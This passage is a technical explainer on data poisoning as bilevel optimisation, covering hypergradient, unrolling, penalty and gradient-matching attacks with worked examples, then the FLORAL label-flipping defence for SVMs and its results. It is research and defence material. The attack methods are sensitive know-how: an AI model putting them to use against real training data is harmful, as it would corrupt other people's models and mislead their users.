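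$$F(w) = \tfrac12 (w - 0.2)^2$$

### Why taking turns gets nowhere

Suppose each side takes ordinary gradient steps while treating the other's current choice as fixed, starting from $x = 0$ and $w = 0$. $F$ doesn't contain $x$, so its slope in $x$ is zero and the attacker never moves. The defender is already at its best response, so it doesn't move either. Yet placing the poison at $-5$ would raise the validation loss from 0.02 to 0.245. Lu and colleagues point out that plain alternating gradient steps fail on poisoning for this reason.

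Support vector machines with a kernel are a partial exception. The formula for the classifier contains every training point whose dual variable isn't zero, so moving such a point changes the validation loss directly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) mentions this case in a footnote. The direct gradient for such a point is not zero, but it still leaves out how the dual variables change when the point moves.

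If the defender leads, the direct gradient is usually not zero, but it can be badly wrong. In a one-dimensional test problem from Naveiro and Ríos Insua, the defender chooses $\alpha$ to maximise $-(7\alpha + \beta^2)$, then the attacker chooses $\beta$ to maximise $-3(\beta - \alpha)^2$. The attacker's best response is $\beta = \alpha$. With $\beta$ fixed, the defender gains 7 for each unit decrease in $\alpha$, so plain gradient steps lower $\alpha$ forever. Accounting for the attacker's response changes the slope to $-7 - 2\alpha$, which is zero at $\alpha = -3.5$. Lowering $\alpha$ past that point makes the defender worse off once the attacker has responded.

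### The total gradient

At the best response, the slope of the defender's loss is zero for every choice of poison:

$$\nabla_w f(x, w^*(x)) = 0$$

If $x$ changes a little, $w^*$ has to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ in the model's parameters, and let $M$ hold the mixed second derivatives, which measure how a change in the poison changes the slope in each parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to $x$ gives

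$$M + H \frac{dw^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx} = -H^{-1} M$$

The chain rule then gives the total gradient, or hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F - M^\top H^{-1} \nabla_w F$$

The first term is the direct gradient, which is zero in the nine-value example. In that example, $H$ is 10 and $M$ is $-1$, so $w^*$ changes by 0.1 for each unit of $x$. The total gradient is $(x/10 - 0.2)/10$.

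At $x = 0$ this equals $-0.02$, so the attacker should move left. With an attacker step size of 10, the distance from 2 grows by 10% at each step. The fourteenth step would land at about $-5.6$, and projection returns it to $-5$, where the loss is 0.245. From any start above 2, the attacker ends at 5, where the loss is only 0.045. At exactly 2 the gradient is zero, even though this is the worst point for the attacker, because the defender's estimate then equals the validation average. The total gradient is correct in all three cases, but it describes only the effect of small changes, so an attacker should try several starting points.

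In the zero-sum version, the attacker maximises the defender's training loss $f$ instead. At the best response, that loss is $0.45x^2$ plus a constant, so $-5$ and 5 are equally good for the attacker under this objective. This version is easier to solve because the slope of $f$ in $w$ is zero at the best response, so the direct gradient, $0.9x$, is already the total gradient. But following that gradient from $x = 1$ leads the attacker to 5, while following the total gradient of $F$ leads to $-5$, where the validation loss is more than five times as high.

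The derivation assumes that the defender's loss is smooth, that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, that no constraint is active there, and that $H$ is invertible. When the loss is also convex, any point with zero gradient is a minimum. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses this to replace the defender's training problem with the equation $\nabla_w f = 0$. In that paper, the attacker fixes the labels of the poisoned points in advance and chooses their feature values between 0 and 1.

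A neural network's loss can also have zero slope at a hump or at a saddle point, which is lowest in some directions and highest in others. Training usually stops before the slope reaches zero, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the gradient computed through the other side's response may then be inaccurate.

### Solving one linear system instead of inverting a matrix

Inverting $H$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack on a small digit-recognition network with more than 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and need roughly 800 gigabytes in single precision.

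The attacker doesn't need the inverse itself, only its product with one vector. The calculation has two steps:

1. Solve $Hq = \nabla_w F$ for the vector $q$.
2. Compute $\nabla_x F - M^\top q$.

This requires one linear system, however many poisoned features there are. Computing $H^{-1}M$ first would require a separate system for every feature.

The conjugate gradient method solves the system without forming $H$ explicitly. It minimises $\tfrac12 q^\top H q - q^\top \nabla_w F$ over $q$ in a series of steps, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo the progress of the earlier ones. If $H$ is positive definite, the method would reach the solution in exact arithmetic in at most as many steps as there are parameters, though in practice people stop much sooner.

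Each step needs only the product of $H$ with a vector $z$, which two gradients of the training loss can approximate:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_w f(x, w + hz) - \nabla_w f(x, w)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number. In the example, the two gradients are $10w + 10hz - x$ and $10w - x$, so their difference divided by $h$ is exactly $10z$. The same method gives $M^\top q$ from gradients with respect to the poison. Automatic differentiation software computes both products exactly, up to rounding, with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

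With one parameter, conjugate gradients finish in one step. At $x = 0$ the right-hand side is $-0.2$, so $q = -0.2/10 = -0.02$. Multiplying by $M = -1$ and subtracting gives the total gradient of $-0.02$ again.

Conjugate gradient can fail when the loss curves downwards in some direction. Suppose $H$ has curvature 1 along one parameter and $-1$ along another, and the right-hand side is $(1, 1)$. The solution is $(1, -1)$. The first step divides by the curvature along $(1, 1)$, which is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the method breaks down. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$ can remove the negative curvature, but it also changes the solution.

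*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, then approximates that matrix one layer of the network at a time. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries. The approximation, KFAC, stores two matrices of a million entries each and inverts them directly. It ignores interactions between layers, so the gradient is still approximate, but it keeps much more curvature information than the common shortcut of replacing $H$ with the identity matrix.

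### Differentiating through the training steps

The attacker can also avoid the condition of zero slope by treating training as a fixed list of calculations and differentiating through them. This is unrolling. With a step size of 0.05, one training step in the example is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.05(10 w_t - x) = 0.5 w_t + 0.05 x$$

Let $s_t$ be the sensitivity of $w_t$ to $x$. It starts at zero and follows $s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + 0.05$. After 1, 2 and 4 steps it is 0.05, 0.075 and 0.094. The exact value is 0.1.

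The attacker can carry the sensitivity forward during training, as here, or train first and then work backwards from the final loss. Naveiro and Ríos Insua derive both versions. The forward version tracks how every parameter depends on every poisoned feature. The backward version needs only one vector of derivatives for the model, but must store the model after every training step.

Stopping early causes two errors. First, the sensitivity is too small, which in the example shortens the attacker's steps without changing their direction. Second, the model itself is not fully trained. If the defender starts at $w = 0$ and takes a single step, the estimate is $0.05x$, so the attacker's gradient changes sign at $x = 4$ instead of 2. With two steps the sign changes at 2.67, and with four at 2.13. An attacker who starts at $x = 3$ and looks one training step ahead therefore moves left, whereas the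 exact gradient points right. In this example, the left end of the interval happens to be the better one.

The size of the first error also varies between parameters. If we add a second parameter with a curvature of 0.1 instead of 10, and the poison pushes equally hard on both, the exact sensitivities are 0.1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second. Four unrolled steps recover 94% of the first sensitivity but only 2% of the second, so the attacker largely overlooks the parameter that the poison can move most. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) show in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that short unrolling generally has this bias towards directions of high curvature.

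They find the same bias in another popular shortcut, the truncated Neumann series, which approximates the inverse Hessian as

$$H^{-1} \approx \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H)^j$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 10$ and $K = 4$, the sum is $0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625$, or 0.094 again. For quadratic losses, $K$ terms of the series match $K$ unrolled steps with the same step size. For other losses, they match only when unrolling starts from a stationary point.

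Back-gradient optimisation, the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, reduces the memory that backward unrolling needs. The attacker trains the model for $T$ steps and keeps only the final parameters. During the backward pass, the attacker runs each training step in reverse to recover the earlier parameters. The attacker optimises one poisoned point at a time, with its label fixed, and takes a projected gradient step after each round of training. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 training steps for a small neural network and 100 for logistic regression.

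This works only if training consists of smooth, reversible updates, though training need not converge. Their listing reverses a step by adding back the gradient at the later parameters, which recovers the earlier parameters only approximately. With $x = 5$, training moves $w$ from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.375, but reversing the second step this way gives 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The error doesn't matter in this example because the second derivatives are the same everywhere, but in a neural network the method would evaluate them at the wrong parameters.

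Exact reversal can amplify rounding errors. Each step in the example halves the distance to $x/10$, so reversing it doubles any error. In single precision, the error becomes as large as the numbers themselves after about 24 reversed steps. Ten poisoned points barely raised the digit-recognition network's error rate, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the gradients were inaccurate or because there were so few poisoned points.

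Other attacks use short unrolling and try to compensate for it. *MetaPoison* (2020) trains many models at once, each at a different stage of training, unrolls a few steps from each, and averages the resulting gradients. The poison is therefore optimized to do harm both early and late in training, but the attacker still never measures the effect of a full training run on the poisoned data.

In *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the attacker perturbs each small batch of data as it arrives, and the defender perturbs it again to try to undo the damage. Each side looks only one step ahead, trying to change the validation loss after the next update. The final loss is the sum of these one-step changes, but maximising each change separately need not maximise the sum, because a harmful step now may leave less room for harm later.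 The paper uses this greedy approach because neither side knows the future batches.

At the other extreme, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates through an entire training run. This removes the truncation error, but the attacker must train a new model from random starting values for every update of the poison.

### Updating both sides together

Total gradient descent ascent, the method behind Lu and colleagues' attack, alternates between attacker and defender updates without running either side's optimization to convergence. The attacker steps along the total gradient, which accounts for the defender's response, and uses conjugate gradients to solve the linear system involved. The defender takes ordinary training steps.

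The formula for the total gradient is exact only at the defender's best response. If the poison is at $x = 3$ and the defender is still at $w = 0$, the formula gives $-0.02$ and the attacker moves left. But the fully trained model would be at $w = 0.3$, where the gradient is $+0.01$ and the attacker would move right. Lu and colleagues therefore usually give the defender 20 training steps for each attacker step. In the example, 20 steps would shrink the gap between $w$ and $x/10$ to about a millionth of its original size. A neural network, however, has directions of low curvature in which 20 steps close very little of the gap.

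The attacker in Lu and colleagues' method trains a second neural network to turn clean examples into poisoned ones, instead of adjusting the poisoned points directly. The chain rule extends the total gradient to this network's parameters. This lets the attacker create thousands of points together, whereas back-gradient optimisation works on one at a time. But the attacker can then produce only the poison that the second network can generate, and Lu and colleagues suspect that theirs was not expressive enough to create very strong attacks on neural networks.

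They also describe two close relatives of the method that change the defender's step. Follow the ridge adds a correction for the attacker's latest move, so if $x$ rises by 1 in the example, $w$ immediately rises by 0.1. Gradient descent Newton divides the defender's gradient by the curvature, which takes $w$ to $x/10$ in one step. Both should reduce the lag in the defender's response, but total gradient descent ascent appeared the most effective in preliminary experiments. All three use the inverse Hessian, so they have the same difficulties when the loss is not convex.

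### Matching gradients with a fixed model

An attacker can avoid computing gradients through the defender's response by not retraining the model. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) starts from a model trained on clean data and finds the direction in parameter space that would cause the desired mistake. The attacker then adjusts the poison so that its training gradient points in the same direction. If the two align well, a defender who trains on the poison will also move the model toward that mistake.

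In the nine-value example, the clean model is at $w = 0$ and the attacker wants to push it left, away from 0.2. A poisoned value at $x$ pulls $w$ towards $x$, so any negative $x$ matches the desired direction perfectly. The method therefore finds the better side of the interval without retraining the model. But it compares only directions, not sizes, so $x = -0.01$ scores as high as $x = -5$. The attacker needs some other way to make the push strong enough.

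The method assumes that a good direction for the clean model remains good throughout training. This assumption can fail. Suppose the attacker may only use values between 0 and 5. At the clean model, every positive $x$ pulls $w$ towards 0.2, so gradient matching scores all of them as counterproductive. But $x = 5$ pulls $w$ past 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the loss from 0.02 at $x = 0$ to 0.045. The total gradient can find this solution from a start above 2 because it follows the retrained model, while gradient matching can't find it from any start.

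The original attack targeted a single image, which gives the attacker one clear direction to match. An indiscriminate attacker has to combine the directions for many test points, and some of those directions may conflict. Lu and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had studied the method for indiscriminate attacks.

### Penalties in place of second derivatives

Penalty methods turn the nested problem into a single one. The attacker chooses both the poison and the model, but loses points if the model is not one that training would produce. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, penalise the squared slope of the defender's loss. For an attacker who maximises $F$, the objective becomes

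$$F(x, w) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \|\nabla_w f(x, w)\|^2$$

and the method raises $\gamma$ gradually. There is no linear system to solve, although differentiating the penalty still requires products of $H$ with a vector.

The penalty is zero wherever the slope is zero, including at a local maximum. On the earlier curve $(w^2 - 1)^2$, for example, the attacker could optimise the poison for a model at $w = 0$, where ordinary training almost never ends. Mehra and Hamm also note that when several models minimise the training loss, their method converges to the optimistic solution, so the poison may do much less damage if real training ends at another of them.

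Another type of penalty uses first derivatives only. It measures how far the model's training loss lies above the lowest possible one:

$$F(x, w) - \lambda \big[ f(x, w) - f(x, w^*(x)) \big]$$

The attacker trains two models on the same poisoned data. One is the defender's usual model, $w^*$. The other, $w_\lambda$, maximises the penalised objective, so it accepts a slightly higher training loss in exchange for a higher $F$. The attacker's gradient is then

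$$\nabla_x F(x, w_\lambda) - \lambda \big[ \nabla_x f(x, w_\lambda) - \nabla_x f(x, w^*) \big]$$

which contains no Hessian. *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023) developed this approach for general bilevel problems. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies a method of the same family to data from which a system learns to predict the results of its actions.

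In the example, the estimated gradient reduces to $\lambda(w_\lambda - w^*)$. At $x = 0$ with $\lambda = 10$, $w^*$ is 0 and $w_\lambda$ is $-0.00202$, so the estimate is $-0.0202$, close to the exact $-0.02$. The estimate is $-0.0222$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $-0.02002$ with $\lambda = 100$.

A larger penalty gives a better approximation if both models are fully trained, but it also magnifies any training error. If $w^*$ is off by 0.001, the gradient is off by 0.01 when $\lambda = 10$, which is half its true value. When $\lambda = 100$, the error is 0.1, five times the true value, and the gradient may point the wrong way. The method in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) needs $\lambda$ to be about $1/\epsilon$ to bring the true gradient down to about $\epsilon$, so high accuracy requires a large penalty.

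Recent work tries to control this noise. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) updates both models once per iteration and uses a projection to limit the distance between them. For some problems, a finite penalty gives an exact solution. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) proves this for a poisoning problem in which the attacker changes the target values of a regression within a total budget.

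Much of the theory also assumes that the defender's loss is strongly convex. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) uses a version of this assumption to prove that the distance between the penalised response and the true one shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Without strong convexity, the point treated as $w^*$ may be a poor local minimum, while $w_\lambda$ reaches a lower one. The bracket then becomes negative, so the penalty rewards the attacker for the defender's poor training.

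### When a warm start biases the answer

After each change to the poison, the attacker can retrain the simulated model from the same starting values (a cold start) or continue from the last model (a warm start). A full warm start trains to convergence each time, and a partial one takes only a few steps. Vicol and colleagues show that cold and full warm starts are equivalent when the defender's loss is strongly convex. In the nine-value example, both end at $x/10$.

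The choice between a warm and a cold start matters when many models fit the data equally well. Suppose the model predicts $az_1 + bz_2$ from two inputs, and its only training point is a poisoned one with target 1. The attacker first sets the inputs to $(1, 0)$, and training from $a = b = 0$ gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The attacker then changes the inputs to $(0, 1)$. A cold start gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, but a warm start gives $a = b = 1$, because the gradient for $a$ is zero when $z_1 = 0$. On a test point with inputs $(1, 1)$ and a correct answer of 0, the warm-started model outputs 2 and the cold-started one outputs 1. An attacker using the warm start would overestimate the damage, since the real defender trains only on the final poison.

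Vicol and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in dataset distillation, which searches for a tiny artificial data set that can replace a large one. They used a warm start to train a classifier of handwritten digits together with a single artificial image. This classifier labeled 90.8% of the original data correctly, while a new one trained only on the final image labeled 12.9% correctly. The first did better because it had retained information from all the earlier versions of the image.

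An attack should therefore be judged on a model trained from scratch on the final poison, as Lu and colleagues do. A warm start can still be a good way to search for attacks. In their experiments, a partial warm start produced stronger attacks than their cold start, which returned to a model trained on clean data. The bias from a warm start may even help a defender who trains against a changing attack, because a model that retains something from earlier attacks may resist several of them, although it is no longer a best response to any single one.

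### Where projection enters

In the nine-value example, projection clips $x$ to the range from $-5$ to 5 after each attacker step. For images, it clips each pixel to the permitted brightness range. If the budget limits the total size of a change, projection shrinks any larger change to the limit. These operations take little compute, but finding the nearest permitted point can be very hard when the permitted set has an irregular shape. For such cases, Mehra and Hamm suggest adding a penalty for breaking the constraint. Lu and colleagues use no projection. They instead train their poison generator to reproduce clean images before the attack begins, which encourages realistic poison but doesn't guarantee it.

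Constraints on the defender cause more trouble because they change the response itself. Suppose the defender keeps its estimate between $-0.3$ and 0.3. With the poison at $-4$, the estimate is $-0.3$ and small changes in $x$ don't move it, so the true sensitivity is zero. The formula $-H^{-1}M$ still gives 0.1, which is wrong because the formula requires the slope of the defender's loss to be zero, and at this limit it isn't. Unrolling through projected training steps gives the correct answer here, since the clipped value doesn't change with $x$. At exactly $x = -3$, the response has a kink, so no single derivative exists.

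*On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023) allows constraints on both sides but assumes that projection onto each permitted set is easy. In a support vector machine's solution, many dual variables normally lie at their bounds, 0 or $C$. A gradient can describe how the variables between these bounds respond to the poison, but only until a variable reaches or leaves a bound.

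Flipped labels raise a more basic difficulty, because the attacker cannot change a label slightly and measure the effect. An attacker could let labels take values between $-1$ and $+1$ and round them at the end, but the rounded labels may do less damage than predicted from the gradient. FLORAL's simulated attacker needs no gradient because it only sorts dual variables, while the defender takes projected gradient steps.

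## Training against flipped labels with projected gradient steps

FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning) trains a support vector machine against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of points with large dual variables, and the support vector machine then takes one projected gradient step on the altered data.

### The minimax alternative

A more direct approach would be a minimax problem, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises:

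$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{y'} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\lambda(x_i), y'_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i \ne y'_i\} = k$$

Here $f_\lambda$ is the classifier with dual variables $\lambda$, and $L$ is the hinge loss or something close to it. Bal and colleagues raise three objections, all of which came up earlier: a high loss need not mean a high error, as Robey and colleagues argue for evasion; an attacker who maximises hinge loss flips only the points farthest from the boundary; and there are too many sets of $k$ labels to search.

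In the problem above, the model stays fixed while the attacker chooses which labels to flip. The total loss is a sum with one term per point, so the attacker can compute how much each flip would add and take the $k$ largest. The number of possible sets would be an obstacle if the attacker anticipated how the model will change, because the damage from one flip would then depend on the others. FLORAL's attacker also sorts the points, but by a different number, so the reason to use FLORAL has to be which points it picks rather than the size of the search.

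### The bilevel program

Write $\tilde y$ for the labels after the attack and $K_{ij}$ for the kernel's similarity between points $i$ and $j$. The model's problem is

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac12 \lambda^\top \tilde Q \lambda - \mathbb{1}^\top \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y(\lambda)^\top \lambda = 0, \;\; 0 \le \lambda_i \le C$$

with $\tilde Q_{ij} = \tilde y_i \tilde y_j K_{ij}$, and the attacker's problem is

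$$\tilde y(\lambda) \in \arg\max_{y'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i \ne y'_i\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i \ne y'_i\} = k$$

The upper level is the usual dual problem of an SVM, with the attacker's labels in place of the original ones.

As written, this program wrongly favours labels that are hard to fit, because for fixed labels the minimum of the dual objective is the negative of the SVM's penalised training loss. In the earlier example with three points on a line, the minimum is $-0.5$ with the correct labels. Flipping the label of the distant point lowers it to $-2$, which counts as an improvement under this objective even though the classifier then outputs $-1$ everywhere.

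FLORAL avoids the problem because its leader treats the flipped labels as fixed at each gradient step, and for fixed labels a lower dual objective does mean better training. The procedure is therefore closer to taking turns than to a Stackelberg game, in which the leader anticipates the follower's response. Bal and colleagues nevertheless prove that it converges to what they define as a Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough.

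### What happens in a round

All dual variables start at zero, so ranking the points would mean nothing at first, and the first round runs without an attack. In every later round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Rank the training points by their current dual variables and take the top $B$ as candidates.
2. Choose $k$ of the candidates at random and flip their labels. All other points have the labels they started with, even if the attacker flipped them in an earlier round.
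3. Compute the gradient of the dual objective, $\tilde Q \lambda - \mathbb{1}$.
4. Take a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient, which gives $z = \lambda - \eta(\tilde Q \lambda - \mathbb{1})$.
5. Project $z$ onto the set of dual variables that the new labels permit.

Bal and colleagues call $B$ the attacker's budget, although only $k$ labels change in a round. In their algorithm listing, $k$ is much smaller than $B$, but they use $B = 2k$ in their experiments. They randomise partly to reduce the risk of settling in a local optimum.

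With $B = 2k$, each candidate has an even chance of being flipped. As long as a point stays among the candidates, its label is therefore reversed in about half of the rounds, and its average effect on the rest of the model is close to zero. The FLORAL paper doesn't discuss this. Roughly, FLORAL cancels the influence of the points with the largest dual variables and lets the others shape the boundary. This should help when the large variables belong to poisoned points and hurt when they belong to correctly labelled points near the boundary. In the largest setting, $k$ is 25% of the training set, so half of all points are candidates.

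For more than two classes, Bal and colleagues train one SVM per class to separate it from the rest, each with its own attacker. The attackers pool their candidates, and a distribution fixed in advance determines the new labels. All the data sets in the experiments have two classes.

### Projection as a shift and a clip

The projection looks for the permitted point nearest to $z$:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac12 \|\lambda - z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y^\top \lambda = 0, \;\; 0 \le \lambda_i \le C$$

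Without the equation, each variable could be clipped separately. To deal with the equation, introduce a multiplier $\mu$ and add $\mu \tilde y^\top \lambda$ to the objective. Completing the square gives

$$\tfrac12 \|\lambda - (z - \mu \tilde y)\|^2 + \text{terms without } \lambda$$

For any given $\mu$, the best choice is therefore to shift each $z_i$ by $-\mu \tilde y_i$ and clip the result:

$$\lambda_i = \text{clip}_{[0,C]}(z_i - \mu \tilde y_i)$$

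The remaining step is to find a $\mu$ for which $\tilde y^\top \lambda = 0$. Raising $\mu$ lowers the variables with positive labels and raises those with negative labels, so $\tilde y^\top \lambda$ never increases. It goes from at least zero when $\mu$ is very negative to at most zero when $\mu$ is very large, so a suitable $\mu$ always exists.

If we knew which variables end up strictly between 0 and $C$, we could solve for $\mu$ directly. Let $I_z$ be the set of those variables, $|I_z|$ their number, and $I_C$ the set of variables at the cap. Then

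$$\mu = \frac{1}{|I_z|}\Big( \sum_{i \in I_C} C \tilde y_i + \sum_{i \in I_z} z_i \tilde y_i \Big)$$

But the two sets depend on $\mu$, so for large data sets Bal and colleagues start from $\mu = 0$, clip the variables, sort them into the two sets, recompute $\mu$, and repeat until $\mu$ stops changing.

### One round with four points

In this example, four training points have labels $(+,+,-,-)$ and dual variables $(0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$, with $C = 1$ and a step size of 0.5. The kernel is the identity, so each point has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The dual variables satisfy the equation, since $0.6 + 0.4 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

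With $k = 1$ and $B = 2$, the candidates are point 1 and one of the two points tied at 0.5. Suppose the attacker picks point 1. The labels become $(-,+,-,-)$. With this kernel $\tilde Q$ is the identity matrix, so the gradient is $\lambda - \mathbb{1} = (-0.4, -0.6, -0.5, -0.5)$ and the step leads to

$$z = (0.8, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75)$$

All four values lie between 0 and 1, but $\tilde y^\top z = -0.8 + 0.7 - 0.75 - 0.75 = -1.6$. The routine's first update sets $\mu$ to $-1.6/4 = -0.4$. This shifts the second variable to 1.1, which clips to 1, and the others to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.35. The sum is now $-0.1$. With point 2 at the cap, the next update is $\mu = (1 - 0.8 - 0.75 - 0.75)/3 = -0.433$, which gives

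$$\lambda = (0.367, 1, 0.317, 0.317)$$

The equation now holds. The flip left point 2 as the only positive example, so its dual variable has to balance the other three and goes from the smallest to the largest. Point 2 will be the attacker's top candidate in the next round.

The algorithm returns dual variables, but the classifier's formula also needs a label for each training point. The listing doesn't specify whether to use the original labels or those of the last round. If training stopped here, the score of point 1 would be $0.367 + b$ with its original label and $-0.367 + b$ with the flipped one.

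In this example, the flip acts only through the projection, because the identity kernel makes the gradient the same for any labels. With a real kernel, flips change the gradient too. Its entry for point $p$ is

$$\tilde y_p \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \tilde y_i K_{ip} - 1$$

which is negative when the point's score, leaving out $b$, falls short of the margin. The step then raises that point's dual variable.

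Suppose points A and B both have positive labels and a similarity of 0.9, with dual variables 1 and 0.1, and ignore all other points. B's gradient entry is $0.1 + 0.9 - 1 = 0$, so a gradient step leaves its dual variable unchanged. If the attacker flips A's label, B's entry becomes $0.1 - 0.9 - 1 = -1.8$, and its dual variable rises by 1.8 times the step size. A's entry only moves from 0.09 to $-0.09$. Flipping a point with a large dual variable thus shifts weight towards its neighbours, which fits the claim by Bal and colleagues that their training makes a model less sensitive to individual labels.

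### Two cautions about the projection routine

The published listing of the routine uses the clipped variables $\lambda_i$ where the derivation uses $z_i$, which looks like a misprint. With $\lambda_i$ in the four-point example, $\mu$ never reaches the correct value of $-0.433$ and ends up alternating between two wrong values. Implementations should therefore use $z_i$.

Even the correct version can fail to converge. *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (Secchin and Silva, 2026) studies projections with bounds and one linear equation. FLORAL's update is equivalent to the Newton step in that paper's method, which uses the current slope of $\tilde y^\top \lambda$ to estimate where that quantity would reach zero. The slope depends on how many variables are strictly inside their bounds, so a step taken where the slope is small can overshoot if the slope becomes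 steeper along the way.

For example, let $C = 1$ and take eight points. Four have positive labels, with $z$ equal to 0.5, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.25, and four have negative labels, with $z$ equal to $-3$, $-1.25$, $-1.25$ and $-1.25$. The correct multiplier is 1.75, but the routine jumps from 0 to 3.5 and back to 0 indefinitely. Secchin and Silva track an interval that must contain the correct multiplier. If a Newton step would leave the interval, they draw a straight line between the values at its two ends and go to where the line crosses zero, which here gives 1.75 immediately.

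FLORAL's routine has no such safeguard, only a limit of 1,000 iterations, but a safeguard should rarely be necessary. If every $z_i$ is between 0 and $C$, all the variables start inside their bounds and the slope only gets flatter as $\mu$ moves away from 0, so the updates approach the answer from one side and cannot overshoot. The experiments use step sizes of 0.0007 or less, so a gradient step will usually leave every $z_i$ close to that range.

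### Results on small data sets

The Moon data set consists of synthetic two-dimensional points that form two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 points and repeated each experiment with five splits of the data. To poison the training set, they trained a linear classifier on clean data and flipped the labels of the points farthest from its boundary. They measured accuracy on test points with correct labels.

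They compared FLORAL with an ordinary SVM and six other methods. Two are neural networks, one of them trained against altered inputs. The other four are SVM defences: LN-SVM corrects the kernel for label noise, Curie removes suspicious points by clustering, LS-SVM relabels points according to their neighbours, and K-LID gives suspicious points less weight. The accuracies at the end of training were as follows:

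| Flipped labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% |

FLORAL loses almost nothing on clean data and gains 5 to 9 points over the ordinary SVM once the attacker flips 15% or more of the labels. These results are hard to reconcile with the objection that distant flips are easy to spot and do little harm to an SVM, because the flips in this experiment are distant, at least from a linear boundary, and the ordinary SVM loses 25 points to them.

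Bal and colleagues tried several values of $k$ for FLORAL and reported the best one for each level of poisoning, which helped its results. Few flips worked best on clean data and many on heavily poisoned data, so a defender who doesn't know the level of poisoning can't choose $k$ this way. They gave LN-SVM, Curie and LS-SVM a similar advantage by tuning them to the true share of flipped labels. The results also depend on the kernel. With a much narrower kernel, $C = 100$ and 25% of labels flipped, Curie ended at 74.4% and FLORAL at 72.0%.

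The ordinary SVM was trained with FLORAL's own code, with the attack switched off. This isolates the effect of the flips, but it probably means the SVM never reached its optimum. Over 500 rounds with a step size of 0.0007, a dual variable that starts at zero reaches the cap of 10 only if its gradient averages about $-29$, ignoring shifts from the projection. Training length clearly matters, since with 15% of labels flipped, the ordinary SVM peaked at 89.2% before falling to 82.3%. Stopping an ordinary SVM earlier might therefore provide part of FLORAL's advantage, although the defender would need some clean data to know when to stop. A comparison with a fully trained SVM would also help.

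Bal and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the attacker accidentally correcting labels that were already wrong. They report that FLORAL's attacker restored 25–35% of the poisoned labels on Moon, but not how many correct labels it flipped. With 125 of the 500 labels poisoned, restoring 30% in a round corrects about 38. If the attacker flips $k = 50$ labels, the other 12 flips make correct labels wrong. If $k = 125$, the other 87 do, and the training set has more wrong labels than before.

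They also tested three published attacks, alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA, which choose flips to increase the loss of the resulting classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used only the images of 1 and 7. There they poisoned the labels with alfa-tilt and, separately, with FLORAL's own rule of flipping points with large dual variables. The table gives final accuracies with 25% of labels flipped:

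| Data and attack | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, alfa | 76.3% | 75.0% | 74.1% (Curie) |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 82.4% | 72.2% | 79.1% (LS-SVM) |
| Moon, LFA | 90.3% | 82.2% | 90.6% (LS-SVM) |
| MNIST, large dual variables | 83.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% (Curie) |
| MNIST, alfa-tilt | 78.8% | 71.3% | 75.4% (neural network trained against altered inputs) |

FLORAL beats the ordinary SVM in every row, including those where the attack differs from the one it trained against. Those rows are better evidence than the MNIST test with FLORAL's own rule, where FLORAL trains against the same kind of attack it is tested on.

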